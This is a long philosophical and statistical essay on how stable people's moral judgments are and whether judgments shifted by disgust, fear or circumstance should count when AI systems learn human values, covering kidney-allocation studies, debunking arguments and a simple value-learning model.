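Hospitals have to decide who gets a scarce organ, and AI researchers have tried to model how people think hospitals should choose. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions switched at random and their details in a different order. The researchers analyzed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

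In one hard pair from the second study, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B would gain 20. A also had two elderly dependents to B's one, and a healthier weight. But B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week after the transplant, compared with 10 for A. Participants chose A 63% of the time, and on average each person gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. That second percentage was 86% and 88% for the other two hard pairs, and 99% or higher for three easy pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

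These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. If someone gives her usual answer with probability q, any two of her answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 24% when q = 0.86. Even someone who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would give her more frequent answer about 62% of the time on average, because one patient would usually come out ahead by chance.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that people switch because the choice is close. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to years of life, waiting time and the other details, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores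 were, the more often the person switched (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43).

Some of these people may have been indifferent. A doctor who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her values. This is a practical problem because hard cases also reveal the most about how people weigh one consideration against another. Nearly everyone agrees about the easy pairs, so answers to them barely distinguish someone who cares mostly about waiting time from someone who cares mostly about years of life.

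The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, predictions from models of the same person matched 80% of the time on average, and those from models of different people matched 73% of the time. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person drew on one session each and so contained more error. Even when the researchers fitted models to imaginary participants who followed one fixed rule, the predictions matched only 89% of the time. About half of the disagreement within a person could therefore come from the fitting.

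### A larger study of the same decision

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed many more people and described the patients by eight features, including past violent crimes and number of children. They analyzed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session.

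On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual answer, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other, and they changed their answers significantly more often when the features were evenly split. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent. Answers may be less stable in the general public, because only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks kept coming back, and those 404 were probably more conscientious than the rest.

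Keswani and colleagues also looked for drift, meaning a gradual change in how a person decides. They fitted a model to each session and measured how far the models agreed beyond chance. Agreement tended to be lower when more time had passed between two sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), so most people drifted little, if at all, over these few days.

The researchers then split participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and on how well their session models agreed with each other. The 147 people in the upper half on both measures had fairly simple models from the start, and over time they relied even more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 people in the lower half on both used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

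This difference affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a separate small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

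A model can have a higher error rate even if it has learned someone's values correctly. If a person gives her usual answer to a hard case 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The timing of the errors is more informative. For the least stable group, models trained on one session became less accurate as people answered more questions afterwards. This decline was significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Purely random variation would not make predictions less accurate over time, so at least some of these people had changed how they decided.

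### Changing one's mind or getting tired

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which AI systems should learn from, from morally arbitrary ones, which they should ignore. A change is legitimate if, for instance, someone has thought more about the cases and better understands what matters to her. Changes due to fatigue, lapses of attention or cognitive biases are arbitrary.

Suppose a woman weighs six features in her first session, but by the fifth she nearly always picks the patient who would gain more years of life. After 300 comparisons, she may have worked out that she cares most about years of life, or she may be tired and looking at one number to save effort. Her choices could be identical in both cases, but an AI system should follow her later choices if she has learned something and her earlier ones if she is tired.

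The researchers acknowledge that they usually couldn't tell which had happened, even with several sessions per person, and call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. That should help, but it probably won't always be enough, because the most consistent participants in their study tended to say that more features mattered to them than their choices reflected. These participants may have taken shortcuts they would not endorse, or they may not have known how they were deciding.

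Experiments can test fatigue and haste more directly. Rehren pooled 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants in all. Researchers in these studies hurried people, distracted them with a second task, wore them out or encouraged them to think carefully. The studies bear on the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that deliberate thinking makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

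The pooled effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was only 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = .057). As in the research on disgust, effects tended to be larger in small published studies, and correcting for this with the trim-and-fill method lowered the estimate to −0.02. Haste, distraction and fatigue therefore seem to change the average judgment about as little as a bad smell does.

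They could still cause much of the instability. If fatigue makes half of participants more willing to sacrifice the one person and the other half less willing by the same amount, the average stays the same even though everyone has changed. An experiment that compares only averages would miss this. To detect it, researchers would have to ask tired and rested people the same questions twice and compare how often people in each group changed their answers.

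### Random variation and shared shifts

Whether a large survey can remove the effect of circumstances depends on whether they push people in different directions or in the same one. A person's rating on a given day can be written as

R = v + s + e

where v is the rating she would usually give, s is a shift that affects everyone that day, and e is random variation that differs from person to person and averages zero. Across n people, the random part of the average shrinks as n grows. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is 1/√n, which for 1,000 people is about 0.03. But s is the same for everyone, so it stays in the average however many people take part.

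The table shows what a survey would typically find if the usual average is 0 and everyone has shifted by 0.2.

| Respondents | Standard error | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.19 to 0.21 |

A shift of 0.2 is small for an individual, about a quarter of the typical change between two occasions, but it is more than six times the standard error in a survey of 1,000. With 25 respondents, the interval is wide enough to include the usual average. With 1,000, the interval excludes the usual average, and with 100,000 the survey gives a very precise estimate of the shifted average rather than the usual one.

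In an online survey, the effects of smells belong mostly to e, because one respondent may have garbage in her kitchen while another is baking bread. An epidemic or a terror attack reaches nearly everyone at once and could produce a real s. A survey could also produce one if all the respondents took it in the same foul-smelling room.

Random variation doesn't always cancel out either. It does for averages on a scale with room at both ends, but not for votes. Suppose 70% of people usually favor Patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of his or her usual answer 14% of the time. The share who vote for A will then be

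0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 0.644

A bigger survey will not bring this figure back to 70%. Most votes still go to A, but A can lose its majority if its supporters switch more often than B's. If 55% of people favor A but vote for B 20% of the time, and B's supporters never switch, A gets only 44% of the votes.

Something similar may happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters' inconsistency is systematically biased in one direction. Removing only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for nearly one prompt in five. That figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because removing any raters can reverse a close vote, and the inconsistent raters may also have held different values from the rest. But if there is such a bias,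 recruiting more raters of the same kind won't remove it.

None of these studies of instability exposed people to disgust or threat, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from either. A rough calculation suggests that disgust contributes very little. With a correlation of 0.66 between occasions, about 34% of the variance in a single rating doesn't carry over to the next one. If people were disgusted on half of all occasions, and disgust always raised their ratings by 0.11 standard deviations, it would add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.11², or about 0.003, to the variance. That is less than 1% of the part that doesn't carry over. Disgust could explain more only if its effects were much larger but differed between people and mostly canceled out in the average.

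Researchers could check this by adding a smell to a study like Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's. One group would judge the same acts in a foul-smelling room one week and a clean room another, in random order. A second group would judge them twice in clean air, to measure how much people's judgments change without the smell. Researchers could then tell whether the smell made answers less stable as well as harsher. About 440 people in the first group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.11, by the formula for panels with ρ = 0.66, compared with 2,600 if each person judged in only one room.

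## Whether judgments made in disgust or fear should count

Suppose a woman rates the wrongness of a theft as 5 in a fresh-smelling room and 6 in a foul-smelling one. Psychologists can estimate how much a foul smell adds to people's ratings, but we can't tell from that estimate which of her ratings to use. The choice depends partly on why we want her rating. If we want to know how wrong the theft was, we should ask whether disgust makes her a better or worse judge of it. If we want to know what she values, we should ask whether the 6 reflects her values or only the smell.

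Whether a moral judgment is correct is a separate question from whether it is the person's own. After a long illness, a man may decide that he owes far more to his family than to strangers. He could be wrong about what he owes, but the conviction could still be his own.

### Considered judgments

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) gives the best-known reason for leaving out judgments made in fear. He tries to describe people's sense of justice by finding principles that match their judgments, much as a linguist looks for rules that match what native speakers find grammatical. He leaves out judgments made in fear because people probably got them wrong, just as a linguist ignores slips of the tongue.

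He calls the rest considered judgments, meaning judgments that people make under conditions favorable to judging well. He sets aside a judgment if the person:

- hesitated over it or has little confidence in it
- was upset or frightened
- stood to gain from the answer

The person must also have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. Rawls thinks the same conditions identify good judgments on other subjects as well as moral ones. For example, most people would trust a frightened witness's estimate of a robber's height less than a calm witness's.

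One objection to Rawls's rule is that calm people sometimes judge worse. Someone who sees a guard beating a prisoner will be upset, and she will be right that the guard is doing wrong. An official who calmly reads about it a week later may miss how bad it was. Rawls can reply that if the witness still condemns the guard once she has calmed down, her verdict is a considered judgment. His rule permanently excludes her verdict only if she no longer holds it when calm, although the rule could also leave out something she noticed at the time and later forgot.

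The rule works less well for a faint smell. The woman in the foul room may not feel upset, and on the misattribution account, the smell affects her most when she hasn't noticed its influence. Her rating of 6 could then qualify as a considered judgment.

But Rawls thinks even considered judgments can be revised. He expects people to compare them with general principles and change one or the other until the two agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. He says people are especially likely to give up a judgment when they find an explanation for it that undermines their confidence in it. The garbage could be such an explanation.

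### The argument from irrelevant factors

The case against the 6 can also be made without any general rule about moods:

1. The smell in the room has no bearing on how wrong the theft was.
2. Without the smell, the woman would have rated the theft 5 instead of 6.
3. A judgment that depends on something with no bearing on its subject is to that extent unreliable.
4. So her 6 is to that extent unreliable.

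Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kumar and May (2019) explain in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that such an argument challenges a person's grounds for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true, so the theft might really deserve a 6. They also point out that psychology alone can't establish the conclusion. An experiment can support the second premise, but the first is a moral claim, though a very safe one here, since hardly anyone thinks that garbage in one room makes a theft somewhere else worse.

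The third premise is the weakest. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, argues that whether an irrelevant factor discredits a judgment depends on how it affects the judgment. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry about something unrelated and then gives her a moral vignette. The anger makes morality seem important, so she reads carefully, notices that someone is suffering an injustice, and condemns the main character. If the experimenter had made her cheerful instead, she would have daydreamed about the weekend and decided that the character's conduct was probably fine. Her condemnation depends on an irrelevant mood, but she reached it by good reasoning.

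Similarly, the smell in the foul room might make the woman alert, so that she notices the wallet contained somebody's rent money and bases her 6 on that. Or she might mistake her nausea for a reaction to the thief, in which case her 6 would rest partly on the smell. Demaree-Cotton says that her example is hypothetical, and the bitter-drink replications, for instance, can't show whether anyone read more carefully. Still, because an irrelevant factor could work in either way, people who want to debunk a judgment have to explain how the factor worked as well as show that it had an effect.

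Her argument also avoids an absurd result. Everyone's moral beliefs depend on where they were born, their health and which problems they happen to have faced. If such dependence were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit every moral belief and most other beliefs too.

### How much the experiments can discredit

Some philosophers have used the research on disgust to challenge whole classes of moral intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that emotions and wording can distort moral intuitions, so people need independent confirmation before trusting them. Joshua Greene argues that emotional reactions of this kind produce the intuitions behind deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.

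These arguments need a stronger empirical premise. Kumar and May say that to show a whole class of beliefs is unjustified, one must show that the beliefs rest mainly on a bad influence, not just that it plays some part in them. They think sweeping arguments therefore face a dilemma. Incidental disgust is clearly a bad basis for a moral belief, but it has little influence. Integral disgust, which the act itself arouses, may have much more influence, but it often carries relevant information and so isn't clearly a bad basis.

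The data mostly support them. *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (May 2014) distinguishes a judgment's severity from its polarity, meaning whether the person thinks the act is wrong at all. In the fart-spray experiment, lower numbers on a seven-point scale meant stronger condemnation. The average rating was 3.75 in clean air and about 3.2 near a sprayed bucket, all on the condemning side of the midpoint. Even for Dan, the student who picked discussion topics, hypnotic disgust left the average rating near the "not at all morally wrong" end. Philosophers usually test their theories by asking which acts are wrong, and a slightly harsher rating of an act that people already condemn doesn't change the answer.

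May also compares disgust with the ease of reading a text, which nobody would call a source of moral insight. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) had people read vignettes in type that was easy or hard to read. An easy vignette after three hard ones received an average wrongness rating of 7.54 out of 10, while a hard one after three easy ones received 8.70. May suggests that disgust might matter about as much as the relief of finding a text legible. The legibility result comes from the same period as the famous disgust experiments and may be exaggerated too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

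One reply is that severity matters in itself. A judge who has already found the thief guilty still has to choose a sentence, and a shift from 5 to 6 could mean extra months in prison. May accepts that degrees of wrongness matter in some contexts. He also thinks people might give a higher rating because they are more confident that the act is wrong, rather than because they think it is worse. That would make the ratings harder to use for sentencing.

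A more serious reply is that small average effects can matter a great deal in close cases. Suppose people condemn an act when it seems wrong enough to pass some threshold, and how wrong it seems varies between people in a bell curve. If disgust adds 0.11 standard deviations, the pooled estimate from Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis, the share who condemn the act rises from Φ(z) to

Φ(z + 0.11)

| Share who condemn the act in a clean room | Share in a foul room |
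|---|---|
| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 96% |

When nearly everyone already condemns an act, disgust changes the verdict of about one person in a hundred. When people are evenly divided, it changes about four in a hundred, which could decide a vote. The effect may also vary between people. An average shift of 0.11 standard deviations could mean that 22% of people shift by 0.5 and the rest don't shift at all. Among that 22%, an even split would become a 69% majority for condemnation.

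Experiments that compare different people can't rule this out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such experiments also can't accurately estimate how much framing (the wording or order of questions) affects moral judgments. They therefore tested the same people under different framings.

Kumar and May cite an analysis by Demaree-Cotton in which roughly 80% of the moral intuitions tested for framing effects did not change. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute May's estimates for framing and argue that framing would cause trouble even if he were right. It might, because if 20% of verdicts reverse when the wording changes, and each act is either wrong or not, then one wording must produce the wrong verdict in each of those cases. Across both wordings, at least 10% of the verdicts are mistaken.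 That is a reason for caution, especially since people can't easily tell which of their verdicts are affected, but not a reason to stop trusting moral intuition altogether.

The same arithmetic suggests that disgust makes moral intuitions unreliable to a lesser degree than ordinary variation over time does. When people judge a sacrificial dilemma twice, a week apart, 14% of their ratings cross the midpoint of the scale even though no experimenter has tried to disgust them.

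The close-case reply therefore gives people reason to be less confident in close verdicts they reach in a foul room, but no new reason to doubt that theft is wrong. Kumar and May accept something like this, since they allow that framing may reverse unconfident verdicts on tricky dilemmas. Jurors in close cases can't set their hesitant judgments aside, as philosophers who follow Rawls can.

### Disgust as a false alarm

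The philosopher Daniel Kelly objects to relying on any kind of disgust to justify moral judgments, including disgust at the act itself. As Kumar and May summarize his 2011 argument, moral disgust, like disgust at germs, errs on the side of caution and so produces many false alarms. Kelly concludes that "repugnance is simply irrelevant to moral justification".

Frequent false alarms from disgust are acceptable when each one wastes only some leftover chicken, but condemning people on equally poor evidence would seriously harm them. So even if sensitive disgust helped our ancestors survive, as supporters of the adaptation view believe, it could still be poor evidence about who has done wrong.

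Martha Nussbaum, who writes on philosophy and law, also gives disgust no positive role in moral or legal judgment, though she gives one to anger and guilt. Kelly also worries that disgust makes it easy to move from disapproving of people to treating them as less than human.

Defenders of disgust reply that these critics hold it to a higher standard than other emotions. *Foul Behavior*, for example, argues that the skeptics haven't shown disgust to be more problematic than other emotions involved in morality. Angry crowds have killed innocent people too. The reply has some force against Nussbaum, because she accepts anger. It suggests that critics may have to distrust other emotions as well, but it doesn't show that disgust is reliable.

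Kumar and May instead reply that people's disgust changes with experience. A child whose parents show disgust at cheating may learn to feel it too, and her disgust will then respond to something that matters. How useful this is depends on what the child learns, because parents can also teach disgust at a despised minority, and the child may feel just as sure.

Disgust can also help people notice facts. In an example from *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May, 2018), an employee spits in his boss's coffee, and a witness's disgust draws her attention to the risk of illness. May compares this to learning from a phone that sharing needles spreads disease. The phone is useful, but sharing needles is wrong because it spreads disease. Similarly, once the witness notices the risk, she can condemn the employee for causing it, and her disgust gives her no further reason to condemn him.

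### Repugnance as wisdom

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, thinks disgust can contain knowledge that people can't put into words. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), written after scientists had cloned a sheep, Kass argues for a ban on human cloning. He admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he says that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

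Kass's best evidence is a list of acts that horrify most people, including incest between a father and a consenting daughter, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He thinks it would be a mistake to distrust this horror because people can't fully explain it, since nobody can fully justify their horror at murder either. He concludes that widespread revulsion is some evidence of a violation, and that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it.

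People follow rules of grammar that they can't state, as Rawls notes in his comparison with language, and their moral sense may work in a similar way. Haidt's story about a brother and sister who sleep together is a possible example. Kumar and May, drawing on the philosopher Peter Railton, suggest that people's discomfort responds to the harm that incest regularly does, which these siblings avoided only by luck. Someone who drove home drunk and hit nobody also did wrong, and a person could sense that the act was wrong without being able to explain why.

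But people have felt the same certainty about things that were not wrong. Interracial marriage, for example, once disgusted many Americans. Kass thinks that losing a repugnance is sometimes a change for the worse, so he needs a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance. The feeling alone can't distinguish them, because people have it in both cases.

*Reasons reflection and repugnance*, a reply to Kass, argues that wise people rely on an intuition over reflective thought only if they developed it through reflection, training and experience, and remain willing to examine it. An experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse deserves attention, even if she can't say what she noticed, because she has seen many patients and learned how they fared. By this standard, revulsion at human cloning was weak evidence that it was wrong. No one had ever met a human clone, so no one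 had learned from experience what cloning does to people.

May's more basic objection is that disgust often comes after the moral judgment. He cites research in which people who were vegetarians for moral reasons found meat more disgusting than those who were vegetarians for their health did. Later work suggested that the moral vegetarians had not simply been more easily disgusted from the start. If someone decides that eating animals is wrong and then becomes disgusted by meat, she can't use the disgust as further evidence that she was right, because she would be counting the same judgment twice.

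In *Repugnance as Performance Error*, May also compares the influence of disgust to that of fatigue. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar, and a disgusted person may likewise judge more harshly without understanding morality any differently. The comparison fits the effect of a bad smell, if a smell affects judgment at all. It fits less clearly in the cases that interest Kass, where the act itself disgusts people, and experiments with fart spray provide little evidence about those cases.

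### Disgust that fits its object

Plakias (2018), in *The response model of moral disgust*, treats disgust as a response to wrongdoing instead of a cause or justification of moral judgments. This view lets someone defend disgust without claiming that it is evidence. She argues that disgust is sometimes a fitting response, as fear is to danger, because disgust is for things that spread and norm violations can spread. If passengers see one man ride the train without paying, more of them may do the same, until the norm of buying a ticket collapses.

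Other philosophers accept a role for disgust but explain it differently. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer criticizes the idea of social contagion and doubts that reasoning about germs carries over so directly to their social counterparts. He proposes that disgust is a moral heuristic, a mental shortcut that could provide evidence of wrongdoing whether or not it tracks anything contagious. *Foul Behavior* holds that disgust is a fitting response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation.

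None of these defenses supports counting the woman's 6. Her disgust fits the garbage, which is rotten and might make her ill, but it isn't a response to the thief. Plakias could say that disgust at the thief would be fitting, because other people may copy him. But that disgust would have a different cause, and the woman could have felt it in a clean room. If she already thinks he did wrong, the fact that disgust fits his act also gives her no new reason to judge it more harshly.

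### What a calm adviser would want

A shift in moral judgment caused by disgust could count because disgust helps people judge correctly, or because the shift expresses what a person values. Some philosophers test for the second using the ideal-adviser view, which holds that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

Peter Railton, one of its main defenders, gave an example in 1986. Lonnie is traveling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. So clear fluids are good for him, even though he craves milk.

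This view was designed to describe what is good for a person, but it extends easily to her moral values. We can imagine the woman at home the next day, rested and aware of how the garbage affected her answer, and ask which answer she would want recorded. She would presumably choose the 5, though she could still choose the 6 if she had thought of a reason for it.

Critics object that a calm adviser may be missing something. Samuel Johnson said that when a man knows he is to be hanged in a fortnight, it concentrates his mind wonderfully. A woman may believe for years that she cares most about her career, until an earthquake comes and she can think only of her brother. On this view, danger reveals values that routine and vanity had hidden. A person who has never been in danger may not know how much loyalty means to her.

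The earthquake may well have taught her something. But danger also produces impulses that people disown. Suppose a man pushes past a child to get out of a burning theater. He has learned how he acts when he is terrified, but he would be ashamed to hear that he has discovered his real values. The two cases differ because she later accepts what she felt and he rejects what he did, not because of the danger or the strength of the feeling. So even the best version of the view that danger reveals values relies on what people think once the danger has passed.

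Research on constructed preferences raises a deeper problem for the ideal adviser. Much of it suggests that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the wording of the question affects the result. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden drew on this to criticize their own field. Other economists had treated inconsistent choices as mistakes, and hoped to recover people's consistent preferences by removing the errors. The three argued that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such agents exist.

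A man might take cake when a cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. He could do this without any error in reasoning, because the cake may look more appealing at the front, and logic doesn't determine how appealing a cake should look. Even with perfect information and unlimited intelligence, he might want cake in one arrangement and fruit in the other.

If moral judgments work this way, the woman may have no true rating for the smell to distort. Her 5 in a clean room would depend on her circumstances just as much as her 6 in a foul-smelling one. Similarly, the calm adviser may only tell us what people value when calm.

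Some moral judgments, though, hardly depend on circumstances. In easy choices between two kidney patients, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The argument from irrelevant factors also doesn't depend on there being a hidden true rating. Its first premise is that the smell has no bearing on the theft, which is true whether or not the woman had a settled opinion before she smelled anything. A judge who sentences people according to the smell of the courtroom has made a mistake, unlike a man who can't say whether he prefers cake or fruit.

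### A test of relevance and a test of endorsement

The arguments on both sides support a middle position, in which the system counts a shift in moral judgment if the circumstance bears on the consequences of the act or the person endorses the shift on reflection, and discounts it otherwise.

The relevance test is whether someone could openly give the circumstance as a reason. "It's wrong to hold a party now, because there's an epidemic" makes sense, but "It's wrong to keep the cash, because this room stinks" doesn't. The test concerns the facts, not the person's feelings, so someone can pass or fail it whether they are terrified or calm.

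A relevant danger can also justify only part of a shift in judgment. Suppose a man greatly overestimates how infectious a disease is, and he rated a crowded house party 2 for wrongness before the epidemic and 6 during it. If he would have rated it 5 with accurate information, the actual danger justifies three of the four extra points. The fourth depends on his false belief, and he will probably drop it when he learns the truth.

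A shift in judgment passes the endorsement test if the person stands by it when she is calm and knows what caused it. Both conditions matter because people are good at defending judgments they already hold. Some hypnotized participants who felt disgust at Dan invented reasons to suspect him. If asked, they might have stood by their ratings and called him a snob. A fair test would involve waiting until the disgust has gone, telling the person about it, and having her judge a similar act before she sees her old answer.

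She should also say exactly what she endorses. She could accept the 6 because she has since thought about the owner's rent, while agreeing that the smell should not have influenced her. In that case the 6 counts because of the rent. Or she could accept the influence itself, as the woman in the earthquake does when she says that fear showed her what matters.

This position partly supports Kass. A person who has reflected on human cloning for years, knows the history of foolish repugnance and still recoils from cloning is expressing something she values, even if she can't explain it. But the fact that she endorses her revulsion doesn't show that cloning is wrong, or give people who don't share it much reason to accept a ban. Likewise, if a bigot endorses his prejudice after calm reflection, it is one of his values, but other people can still condemn it.

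### A smell, an epidemic and an attack

The foul smell is the easiest case because it has no bearing on the consequences of keeping the cash, and probably no one wants a smell to influence their view of theft. We should go by the woman's rating of 5 unless she has found an independent reason for the 6. This choice matters less than the famous experiments suggested, because disgust has so little effect on the average rating.

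An epidemic makes handshakes, crowded parties and unwashed hands more dangerous, so harsher judgments of these acts pass the relevance test as long as the danger lasts. They count as the same values applied to new facts, as when the woman who had welcomed a handshake came to think it wrong. But the epidemic has no bearing on whether a man may leave the family business for its main competitor, and people who worried about COVID-19 judged acts of this kind more harshly too. If worry caused the extra harshness, which Henderson and Schnall's studies can't establish, the harshness fails the relevance test and counts only if people endorse it later.

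Some shifts in moral judgment during an epidemic would serve a purpose but fail both tests. For example, serving apple juice from a sterile bedpan infects nobody. A person who judges it more harshly when infections rise may have a disease-avoidance system that is working as it evolved to, which explains her reaction but doesn't justify it. If she knows the bedpan is clean and has no other objection, she has no reason to condemn the host.

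Judgments made in the month after an attack are harder to assess because people's views change in several ways at once. After the London bombings, people on the left expressed more loyalty to Britain and less support for equality for all groups. A bombing can be evidence that another one is likely, so it is relevant to whether to search bags at stations, but not to whether British Muslims who had nothing to do with it deserve equal treatment. The fall in support for equality therefore fails the relevance test, unless people were judging a specific policy that the new danger affected.

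People might later endorse or reject the rise in loyalty. Some of it may have been solidarity with the victims, which many people would be glad to have felt, and some may have been a wish for safety that they would no longer recognize a year later. To find out, researchers would have had to interview the same people before and after the bombings, tell them how their answers had changed, and ask which changes they accepted. The surveys interviewed different people each time, so nobody can now apply the endorsement test to the rise.

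### When people calmly endorse what fear produced

Suppose researchers had gone back and one woman had given a clear answer. Before the attack, she had thought carefully about patriotism and found it a bit foolish. The attack frightened her into a strong loyalty to her country. Two years later, she is no longer afraid, knows that fear started the change, and is glad she changed. Her loyalty passes the endorsement test as well as anything could.

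But her earlier self was just as calm, and if someone had told her then that a bombing would make her a patriot, she would have rejected the loyalty as a kind of damage. The endorsement test therefore gives opposite answers before and after the attack. The relevance test doesn't help, because the attack is little evidence about whether people should love their country.

Her later self has been through more and knows both outlooks, but that may not be enough reason to give her priority, since people who join a cult also know both outlooks and many of them calmly endorse the change. Discounting every value that began in fear would exclude too much. Some people came to care about peace because a war terrified them, and it would be odd to say that they don't really value it. It would also be unfair to single out fear, because her earlier doubts about patriotism may have come from a comfortable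 childhood or her friends' opinions, and she didn't choose those by careful reasoning either.

Correcting her beliefs would help in some cases. If she thinks another attack is almost certain, and her loyalty fades when someone shows her the real risk, then her loyalty depended on a mistake. But if she has the facts right and her loyalty remains, there is no error to correct.

The ideal-adviser view has the same difficulty, because it leaves open which calm and informed version of her should give the advice. Rawls saw a related problem in his own method. The judgments people start from may affect where their reflection ends, but he thought it useless to speculate about this because such matters are "far beyond our reach". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would probably doubt that there is a deeper self who could settle the dispute. To choose between the woman's two outlooks, we would need to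 know how much authority a person's earlier values have over her later ones, and we can't learn that from either test.

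## How a value learner could handle judgments shifted by circumstance

If the designers of a value learner leave people's circumstances out of its data, it will learn from a frightened person's answer exactly as it learns from a calm person's.

### Values and circumstances in one formula

Suppose a system learns from yes-or-no answers about whether acts are wrong. A simple model of the chance that a person condemns an act is

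P(condemn) = σ(w·x + b·c)

- x is a list of numbers that describe the act, such as how much money the owner of the wallet lost.
- w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and stands for the person's values. To get w·x, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results.
- c is 1 if the person was disgusted or threatened when she answered, and 0 if she wasn't.
- b is how much that state adds to her tendency to condemn.
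- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and higher totals give higher probabilities.

For the man who keeps the cash, let x contain a constant 1, the owner's loss in hundreds of dollars (2), and a 1 because he could easily have returned the money. If the weights are −1.2, 0.5 and 0.6, then w·x is −1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.4. A calm person condemns him with probability σ(0.4), or 60%.

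The experiments report effects as d, which we need to convert into b. The formula is equivalent to assuming that a person condemns an act whenever it seems wrong enough, and that how wrong it seems varies from answer to answer following a logistic distribution. This distribution looks much like a bell curve and has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so a shift of d standard deviations adds about 1.81d to the total.

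Landy and Goodwin estimate that d is 0.11 for incidental disgust, which makes b about 0.20 and raises the chance of condemnation from 60% to σ(0.6), or 65%. If d were 0.5, as some early experiments suggested, b would be about 0.91 and the chance would be 79%.

If a fifth of the answers came from disgusted people and the system has no record of c, it will learn a rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% = 61% in the first case and about 64% in the second. If the calm rate is the right target, the system is off by about one percentage point in the first case and four in the second.

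The error can be worse if people judge different acts in different states. Suppose a company asks about theft in January and about disloyalty in June, just after a terror attack. Every question about disloyalty has c = 1, so the system's estimate of the weight on disloyalty will include b. The system will predict that people always mind disloyalty as much as they did that June.

The formula also assumes that disgust or danger makes every act seem worse by the same amount. If danger makes people care more about loyalty in particular, as supporters of the adaptation view expect, the weights themselves have to change:

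P(condemn) = σ((w + cΔ)·x)

Here Δ lists how much the state changes each weight. With enough data, researchers could learn which formula better predicts people's answers, but they still wouldn't know whether the change was a mistake.

### The same answers from different values

Suppose a woman asks a system to screen applicants for treasurer of her club and to reject anyone whose past conduct she would probably condemn. One applicant once kept some money he found. For this act, w·x is −0.1, so she condemns it 48% of the time in a clean room and 52% in a foul one.

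If the smell biases her, the system should accept him whatever her kitchen smells like. If her values really change with her surroundings, it should reject him until the smell is gone. Both interpretations predict the same answers in both rooms, so no number of questions like these would settle which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behavior and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any R, some p fits this behavior, because a planner could ignore R and produce the same actions.

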